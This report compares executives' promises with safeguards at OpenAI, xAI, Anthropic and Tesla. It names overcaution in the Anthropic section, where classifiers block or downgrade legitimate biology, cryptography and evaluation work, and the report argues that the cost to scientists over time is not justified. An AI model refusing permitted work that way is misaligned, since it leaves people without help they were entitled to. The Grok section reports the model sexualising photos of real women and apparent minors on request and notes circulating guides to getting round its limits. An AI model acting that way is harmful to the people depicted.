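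Some employees wondered what sexual content had to do with OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", although in August Altman had given sexual content as an example of an easy way to grow. The Next Web suspects that the investors' objection was decisive. It may well have been, but the council, the lawsuits over users' deaths and the engineering trouble were also reasons not to go ahead.

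OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan. In September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported, in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), that the company was still studying the idea but had set no launch date, and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. A month later, the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users, and found that safeguards OpenAI said were included did not work as promised, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. This matters for any revival because an age gate must both recognise teenagers and give them a safer product.

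### Grok's "spicy" setting

xAI never claimed to be reluctant. It advertised Grok from the start as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In the summer of 2025 it released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. An xAI employee said that it could "do nudity" and "create realistic videos of humans".

That combination immediately alarmed consumer groups. On 15 August 2025, a coalition of fifteen organisations asked American authorities to investigate, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). At the time, Grok Imagine was part of a standalone app, which made it somewhat harder to use a photograph of a real person.

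According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users on X in December 2025. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, describes how this let a stranger take an ordinary photograph from someone's post, have Grok sexualise it, and circulate the result on the same network. The person in the picture might find it among the replies to their own post.

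Within days users were doing this in enormous numbers, mostly to women. Some of the pictures appeared to show children.

### Musk's posts and xAI's policy

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", along with any sexualisation of children. On paper, then, the worst of what users were doing was against the rules. The wording is less clear about the commonest sort of request, which was to put a clothed woman into a bikini or transparent underwear. Such a picture can humiliate her without being pornographic in the usual sense of the word.

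Musk's early reaction did not make the rule clearer. On 2 January 2026 Reuters reported that he had responded with laughing emojis to AI edits of famous people in bikinis, including one of himself. Like Altman's Ghibli portrait, his reaction invited users to make similar images. It was more troubling because, while Musk can laugh at a picture of himself, other users were editing photographs of women who had not been asked. A user who saw the platform's owner laughing at such edits could easily conclude that the company didn't mind.

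On 14 January he stated the rule explicitly. He wrote that with the adult content setting on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films on Apple TV, with variations for other countries' laws. The post, which had about 1.3 million views, was consistent with the acceptable use policy and made the same comparison with films that Altman had made in October.

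Grok's looser rules, like ChatGPT's, depended on a classifier. ChatGPT had to distinguish adult users from minors, while Grok had to distinguish real people from imaginary ones, and adults from children, in its pictures. Recognizing a real person should be fairly easy when a user uploads or points to a photograph, since the person in it is usually real, but Grok still made the requested edits.

According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia's lawyers allege that xAI's published system prompts, its standing instructions to Grok, told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. If so, xAI's instructions made Grok less likely to refuse requests for images that the company's policy forbade users to create. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the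 EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) says that for most of 2025, xAI reportedly had only two or three people on the team responsible for preventing major harms. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year.

Musk's role has become part of a criminal inquiry. In March 2026 Le Monde reported, in an article that Vergnolle cites, that French prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. No court has tested this suspicion.

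### How many images

Critics most often cite a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has been in conflict with Musk for years. The group estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days from 29 December 2025, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

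These estimates are closer than they seem. The first, which also counts men and children, works out to roughly 270,000 images a day, and the second to 200,000.

The figure for children, 23,000, is less certain. The group extrapolated it from a random sample of 20,000 images, so it is based on roughly a hundred pictures that reviewers saw and could be off by a fifth in either direction from chance alone. Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images that appeared to sexualise a child may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even half that figure would amount to about a thousand such images a day.

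### The restrictions that came afterwards

xAI's first response was to stop people who did not pay from generating or editing images with Grok on X. This reduced the number of people who could make such requests and made the rest easier to identify, since they had given payment details. It did not change which requests Grok would carry out. Virginia's lawyers say that it "simply made that generation profitable".

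In mid-January X announced that it had also taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These seem to have had more effect. When 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI later that month, the North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that recent measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. The attorneys general still wanted to know how xAI would stop Grok from producing any more. They also asked the company to delete the existing images, take action against the users responsible and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

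But the new measures covered the Grok account on X, and people could still use Grok's separate app and website. In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Dozens of images is far fewer than 200,000 a day, but WIRED searched one website and didn't try to count everything Grok produced.

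The January announcement therefore created a new conflict. The company, which had earlier promised more permissiveness than its policy allowed, was now promising limits while parts of its product remained permissive. Virginia alleges that X's statements about the fix were "false, deceptive or misleading", and the state's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the state sued.

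### What regulators have done so far

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, announcing temporary bans on the product in January 2026. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations, but neither had reached a decision by early December.

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. When X announced its technical measures, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The Online Safety Act covers only services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. On 3 February Ofcom concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. It could investigate X for letting the images spread,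 but not xAI, which had built the tool. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers ran their own test accounts on X and Grok.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case further. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could reach some age-restricted pornography on X under specific conditions. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom set aside its inquiry into the duties that protect children from harmful content. It is still investigating whether X met its duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom finds that X failed, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

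The European Commission is examining X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely enough related that X had to assess it, and she doubts that Europe needed new rules when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. A new EU ban on AI tools for "nudification", or undressing people in pictures, took effect at the beginning of December 2026.

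In the United States, the pressure has come from lawsuits. Three teenagers, two of them minors, sued xAI in federal court in California in March 2026, and Baltimore filed a consumer protection case the same month. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) also names X and SpaceX. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and both accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that releasing the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful regardless of what the companies said about it. Penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the totals would depend on how the courts count violations.

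SpaceX Super Intelligence, as xAI is now called, blames the users. It told the Associated Press that explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place on X or in Grok", that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). This defence is weaker because, in the first weeks, a picture and a few plain words were often enough to misuse Grok, although some users did trade elaborate prompts for getting past its limits.

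The company also sued to challenge a Minnesota law against nudification. It says it doesn't object to a ban on distributing fake nude images of real people without their consent, but that this law goes much further. Its complaint cites Musk's posts on X, News From The States reports. So the company's lawyers, at least, treat those posts as something a court should consider.

By the summer, SpaceX had to disclose the affair as a business risk. In the filing for its stock market listing, it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

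### Why the order mattered

ChatGPT was refusing requests for sexual content when Altman made his promise, and it continued to do so while OpenAI argued about the plan. The delay caused the company some embarrassment and disappointed some users, but it exposed nobody to the new feature. Objectors only had to show that the feature wasn't ready, and could cite each unsolved problem as a reason to wait, whereas after a launch they would have had to persuade OpenAI to take it away.

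At xAI, delay had the opposite effect. The editing tool was already live, and by the estimates above, each day of delay added at least 200,000 sexualised images. Anyone who wanted restrictions had to get them built and released while users were looking for ways around them. Even a perfect fix would have come too late for the people whose pictures were already circulating.

The cases differ in other ways, so the order can't explain everything. Adult mode would have produced text for the user who asked for it, while Grok's edits humiliated third parties. Even if OpenAI had launched in December with its faulty age check, it would not have caused a wave of fake nudes. OpenAI also faced pressure from investors worried about its reputation, a council it had publicly appointed, and lawsuits over users' deaths. A company under less pressure might have kept to Altman's date and dealt with the 12%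 later.

xAI chose to move the editor into a social network full of other people's photographs before Grok reliably refused to undress real people. The coalition of consumer groups had described the danger four months before the wave, when the editor was still in a separate app that made real photographs harder to use. xAI could have kept it there until the refusals were reliable.

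## Do safeguards block the scientific work that executives promise?

Anthropic took the precaution that xAI had skipped and put strict biology and cybersecurity filters on its strongest public model before releasing it. Some researchers then agreed with the company about what AI could do for science but complained that its safeguards were too broad, the opposite of the complaint about Grok.

The best-known promise comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Altman said at the White House in January 2025 that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. Hunt (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that AI executives were "betting big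 on biology" by October 2026.

Amodei has also warned about the same abilities, telling a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. His promise and his warning both depend on models becoming good at biology, so a company that believes the promise has more reason to install a filter.

OpenAI also restricts its models in these fields, but the effect on honest scientists is poorly documented. Anthropic is the better case to examine because it has described its filters in some detail.

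### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. At launch, this "fallback", as Anthropic calls it, applied to most requests about biology and chemistry.

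In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In one study, Mythos 5 worked without human help and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. But a drug researcher who read these results and subscribed to Fable 5 would have got most answers from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic named the right model each time, but readers could easily miss the distinction. The trade news site pharmaphorum missed it in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, which describes the company as extolling "the qualities of Claude Fable 5 as a tool for drug design".

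Anthropic kept marketing to scientists over the summer. Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) introduced an app with ready-made connections to genomics tools and described AI's potential to "dramatically accelerate the pace of scientific discovery". On 27 August the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. In the same announcement, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would stay limited to Opus models for now. It disclosed this limit clearly, and Opus is a capable model, but Anthropic had been advertising drug designs from a different model.

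Anthropic's written rules don't forbid this work. The company's *Usage Policy* (2026) states that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry. A drug developer could therefore follow every rule and still get no answer from the strongest public model.

### Why the filter was so broad

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the safeguards. In its tests, Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could have given a malicious actor abilities they would not find elsewhere. Harmless and dangerous work can also look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. People who want to do harm can present their work as ordinary research.

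One of Anthropic's tests measured a skill that is useful for designing both gene therapies and dangerous viruses. Modified viruses often carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The Mythos models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

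A classifier typically scores how dangerous a request looks, and the company chooses the score above which requests are blocked. As with ChatGPT's age check, this choice involves a trade-off. A higher threshold blocks fewer legitimate requests but lets more misuse through, and only a better classifier can reduce both errors at once.

When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests in a month, and that 100 of them are attempts at misuse. A strict filter catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 2% of the honest requests:

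misuse blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95

honest requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

misuse as a share of everything blocked: 95 ÷ 20,093 ≈ 0.5%

For every attempt at misuse that it stops, the filter also stops about 210 honest requests. The company could raise the threshold or build a better classifier. With more invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Filter | Honest requests blocked | Misuse caught | Misuse missed | Honest share of blocked requests |
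|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20,000 | 95 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 3,000 | 80 | 20 | 97.4% |
| Better classifier | 3,000 | 95 | 5 | 96.9% |

Most of the requests that even the better classifier blocks are honest, so complaints from many biologists don't prove that a filter is badly made. A fair judgment compares the harm done by wrongful blocks with the harm done by missed misuse. Raising the threshold spares 17,000 honest requests and lets through 15 more attempts at misuse. That is worthwhile only if the average missed attempt does less harm than about 1,130 wrongful blocks (17,000 ÷ 15).

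The strict filter is easy to defend if a wrongful block only means a somewhat worse answer from Opus, while an attempt the filter misses carries even a small chance of an epidemic. But if the stronger model can bring treatments forward by years, as Amodei promises, wrongful blocks are more harmful, because some of those 17,000 requests may belong to work that would save lives.

Anthropic knew that its filter would stop many legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It also argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. This is a good argument for launching with the filter, since biologists kept the Opus model they had been using and everyone else got Fable sooner. But the argument becomes less convincing the longer the filter stays in place.

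### What counts as a false positive

Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks and covers every topic, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and we can infer little from it about how often biologists are blocked. If 3% of all sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back to Opus, the average could still be below 5%.

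In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, and fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in the company's tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to detail the harmless uses that should be allowed, with advice from internal and outside experts. The change mainly helped students, clinicians, and people with everyday questions about lab results or symptoms. But Anthropic did not publish the fallback rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless requests the classifier still stops.

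Anthropic's definition of a false positive is also narrower than a scientist might expect. It sorts requests into clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and harm), very likely benign, and clearly benign. It deliberately blocks dual-use requests, which include virology, toxicology and molecular design. When the filter stops a virologist working on a vaccine, the block therefore doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic could eliminate false positives and still block most professional biology. It acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for such research.

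The same problem affects the figures for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that the new filters produced 60% fewer false positives. The company attributed part of the drop to a new policy that let users look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. So the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier became at telling honest users from attackers.

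Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* later extended the restrictions to new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. This is likely to affect honest researchers as well, because cryptographers test codes by trying to break them.

By November, readers could compare the two versions on one benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap is small, but it understates how often they intervened if an Opus model completed the flagged tasks, as it did in most such cases when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1. For protein design, Anthropic published a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but none for Fable 5.2, so the safeguards' effect is unknown in the area where it is probably greatest.

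### Researchers' complaints

Few named people have described having work blocked, and most of their accounts are not about biology. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who tested Fable 5 early, complained that the fallback triggered "way too often", according to Tech Brew.

Behnam Neyshabur, formerly a principal scientist at Anthropic, wrote a sarcastic post in the voice of a model that could not help with AI for cancer. On Alzheimer's disease, the model was becoming "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part of it". That phrase suggests a restriction on AI research, although the post could easily be read as a complaint about biology filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists AI model engineering among the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers screened.

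Researchers were also angry that some of the downgrades would be invisible, pharmaphorum reports. Anthropic soon agreed to alert users. Without an alert, a researcher may unknowingly rely on a weaker model's answer and abandon a promising idea.

Sebastian van de Meer, who writes a German blog on IT security, gives the most detailed account in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In September 2026 the safeguards interrupted his session with Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one Fable 5 first fell back to, and Opus 4.8 took over. He explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger them. According to the notice he received, users might be seeing such a block for the first time on an Opus model. Strict filters had therefore spread beyond Fable, which weakens the argument that users could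 carry on with Opus as before.

The filters also made Anthropic's claims harder to check. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus. Some organisations also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Until outsiders can test the unfiltered model, they have to rely on the company's own account of much of what the model can do in biology.

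### Does vetted access solve the problem?

Anthropic addresses this through vetted access. It checks customers and relaxes some safeguards for those it approves. By November this was central to how it sold its strongest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

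Vetting is a sensible response to the base-rate problem because it changes who is asking. If misuse were ten times rarer among approved users than in the example above, the strict filter would block about 2,100 honest requests for every attempt at misuse it caught, making it much harder to justify for those users.

However, credentials are imperfect evidence of good intentions. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September 2026 case studies of misuse included scientists. Checking that a user is a biologist would not necessarily have stopped them. Approved users therefore still need monitoring, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for that purpose.

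Access to biology has also come slowly. In June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to join "in the coming weeks". It had enrolled its first participants by 27 August, eleven weeks later, and by November organisations could apply through a recently expanded programme. The scientists who subscribed in June couldn't have known how long they would wait, although five months is short in drug development.

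Access has been easier to get in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the general models block "most cyber work" and describes three levels of access for security teams. Van de Meer applied on the day of his interrupted session and says he got access after an identity check.

Vetted access largely resolves the conflict between the promise and the safeguards for established American laboratories, but it helps researchers elsewhere less. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. Even an approved laboratory can't be sure of keeping access. Anthropic had earlier suspended access to Mythos 5, and restored it to some US organisations only after the government approved.

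Scientists without an institution are also at a disadvantage, because the invitation to apply for Mythos is addressed to organisations. Money is another barrier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that requiring both approval and a large budget widened the divide between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity. The same could easily happen in biology, where a small laboratory may have neither the staff to handle an application nor the money to use the model heavily.

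Anthropic's own scientists already use Mythos. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) describes the company's move from computer evaluations to laboratory work. So Anthropic is developing drugs while deciding which outside drug developers may use its best model. That is a conflict of interest even if it handles every application fairly. Independent review of rejected applications would make its decisions easier to trust.

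## What followed when Tesla's chief executive contradicted the manual?

Anthropic's filters sometimes block scientists from uses of its models that its chief executive has promised. Musk, who also runs Tesla, has encouraged behaviour that Tesla's safeguards are meant to prevent. The owner's manual tells drivers to watch the road at all times, and a monitor in the car warns those who don't and eventually locks them out of the driver-assistance system. Musk has suggested that drivers don't need to pay that much attention.

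Driver assistance is the most litigated version of this conflict because a crash can kill someone in a second, and the victim may be a stranger who never accepted any terms of use. The car also records whether the software was on, which warnings it gave and whether the driver was holding the wheel. The dispute is nearly always the same. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* links Tesla's Autopilot software to more than a dozen American deaths and notes that every fatal crash involved a distracted driver. Tesla can therefore always reply that the driver ignored the instructions. That reply had worked well until 2025. Tesla had won two jury trials in California and settled at least four other fatal cases, according to The Independent's *Two Tesla court cases raise the question*.

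### How the car checks on its driver

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a paid upgrade, does more and does not require hands on the wheel. Both are "Level 2" systems on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, so the driver must supervise them and remains responsible for the car.

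The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how the safeguards worked in a 2019 Model S. The driver first had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked. Each time the driver engaged it, the car issued a message to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. If the driver seemed inattentive, the car sounded warnings. Ignoring them led to a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but the driver could cancel it by putting the car in park and then back into drive.

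The monitor also couldn't detect where the driver was looking, because it sensed only the slight force that hands put on the steering wheel. Marquette University Law School mentions owners who got around it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, eventually concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive while the system encouraged them to trust it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update that made the warnings more frequent. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the recall. Tesla now also uses a cabin camera that can detect a phone in the driver's hand.

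### Permission to text

On 4 December 2025, a user on X asked Musk about texting while driving with the latest version of Full Self-Driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." A month earlier, he had told shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road", and that Tesla would probably allow texting within a month or two, once it had closely reviewed the safety statistics. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text while driving*, contrasted these remarks with the Model Y manual, which reads, "Do not use handheld devices while using Autopilot features."

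That sentence names Autopilot, while Musk was talking about Full Self-Driving, so a very literal reader might say the two don't conflict. State law is less ambiguous, since texting at the wheel is illegal nearly everywhere in the United States. Montana is the exception in the federal statistics that Rogelberg cites. A driver who relies on Musk's statement could still be fined.

He may have meant only that the monitor would now allow texting, but nobody could tell from a seven-word reply. His condition is also hard to meet, since a driver who is typing can't easily judge the surrounding traffic.

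Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that these systems are designed to support an attentive driver, so existing safety assessments no longer apply if Tesla encourages drivers to do something else. Musk said Tesla would consult statistics, but these would come largely from drivers whom the car was forcing to watch the road, so they would be little help in predicting what happens when the car stops forcing them to.

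### The regulator's complaint about seven posts

NHTSA had already complained to Tesla about mixed messages. In April 2024 Tesla briefed the agency on a free trial of Full Self-Driving and stressed that it used the manual, the car's screen and a YouTube video to tell drivers to stay in control. Gregory Magno, a division chief in the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, replied in May with an email about seven posts or reposts by Tesla's account on X. Krisher (2024) reported in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive themselves* that Magno thought the posts conflicted with those instructions and might lead people to see the system as a "chauffeur or robotaxi". One post described a man who had used Full Self-Driving to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. Magno asked Tesla to "revisit its communications".

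The Independent later wrote that regulators had warned Musk to stop suggesting that the cars drive themselves. If this refers to Magno's email, it overstates what happened. The seven posts came from the company's account, and Magno made a request, not an order.

The email became public in November 2024, when NHTSA attached it to a letter about a new investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in glare, fog and dust. The agency had opened the investigation after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In October 2025 it opened another, into reports that the software had run red lights and swerved into other lanes. Both investigations concern how the software drives. Musk gave his answer about texting two months after the second investigation began.

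### The crash on Card Sound Road

The case that tested Musk's statements before a jury goes back to 2019. George McGee had bought a Model S early that year, partly for his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and his home in Key Largo, Florida. In about three months he had 23 strikeouts, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued on Autopilot.

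On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving home along Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road with almost no lighting. The manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it there. He had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings on that drive, and was one chime away from another strikeout. Cruise control would have held the car to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road, but McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering. He was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and reached down for it.

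The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) explained that the detection ran in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. As proof that McGee was in control, Tesla noted that the sensor had registered his hands on the wheel for at least the last twenty seconds. This also illustrates a flaw in the monitor, which counted hands on the wheel as enough even while he was looking at the floor.

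### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could hear their claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. On the design claim, the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that the monitor did too little to keep them attentive. Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, thought Tesla could have prevented the crash by disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. The plaintiffs also faulted the car for not braking or warning McGee about the Tahoe.

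She dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim, which dealt most directly with what Tesla had said. The law firm WSHB explains that such a claim requires a duty of care between the parties, and Tesla owed the plaintiffs no such direct duty. Benavides and Angulo had been standing next to a parked car and had not relied on a Tesla advertisement. Musk's statements could therefore reach the jury only as evidence for the other claims.

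Bloom's order quotes many of Musk's statements. Musk had said that radar gave the cars "superhuman sensors". In September 2016 he said that the car would brake for any large, dense object in its way, even "an alien spaceship", and would probably do so better with Autopilot on. A month later he said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a 2017 TED talk he predicted that owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove in about two years, which was roughly when McGee crashed. Tesla had also released a video with the message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It had staged parts of the video, and one car crashed during filming.

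Bloom overstated one of Musk's claims. She wrote that two days before the crash he had claimed that Autopilot was too advanced to need driver monitoring. In the passage she quotes, however, he said that the car would keep checking for hands on the wheel for "at least six months or something like that", and that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe. His prediction was rash and made the change sound imminent, but he did not tell owners to stop paying attention yet.

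His remarks about braking are more damaging, because they described what the system would do on the road and the manual contradicted them. It warned owners never to rely on automatic emergency braking to avoid a collision, and warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 50 miles an hour.

### What McGee had heard and believed

There was no evidence that McGee had heard or read any of Musk's statements, or seen the video about the driver who was there for legal reasons. He did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched other videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel.

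McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at the sign was his job. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. "If there was a parked car, it would stop and not hit it," he said in his deposition. At the trial he testified, "I trusted the technology too much." CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), which relays notes from people in the courtroom, reports him saying that he grew "too comfortable" as one successful drive followed another. He answered "I don't believe so" when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked whether he would have reached for the phone in any other car.

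McGee had just watched a video of himself killing someone when he gave that last answer, which is convenient for him and can't be checked. Still, he could consistently believe both that he was responsible and that the car would stop. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but expects a competent first mate to step in. A warning that the driver is responsible doesn't correct the mistaken belief that the car will step in. McGee said he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual.

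McGee's beliefs closely match what Musk had said about braking, but he seems to have got them from the car itself, Tesla's other material and months of uneventful driving. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that whether McGee had relied on Tesla's claims was irrelevant to whether the company had to warn drivers at all. A company need not warn of an obvious danger, and obviousness depends on what a reasonable person would think. Judge Bloom found that, given Tesla's many claims about Autopilot, a jury could doubt whether the average consumer would know not to trust it to avoid collisions.

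There was little direct evidence of what the average consumer thought. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Bloom called this a significant number, and it is if those people own the cars, but the great majority were not confused on that point. The plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Other researchers have run experiments on that question.

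### The award

The trial began in Miami in July 2025, and the jury returned its verdict in August. It found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages, which cover the harm suffered, at about $129 million in total, including $70 million for Angulo, who had asked for $54 million. Tesla owes only its share:

$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $42.6 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports.

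### Tesla's case

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash, and much of its argument is strong. It had warned him in the manual, on the screen when he first enabled Autosteer, and every time he used it. It counts one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact, including one that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. McGee hadn't read the manual, and Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning can't be the cause of an injury if the person never read it. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had put the manual only on the touchscreen, where it was hard to find. Tesla answered that McGee hadn't read the paper manuals of his earlier cars either.

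Tesla defends the design by saying that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac limited it to certain roads, because Cadillac was selling a hands-free system. Only four cars watched the driver with a camera. According to Tesla's tests, none of the top-rated cars of that year could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. This is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one on the strikeouts. Tesla had recorded all 23 of McGee's strikeouts and let him carry on, though it needed no new technology to make a lockout last longer than it takes to shift into park and back.

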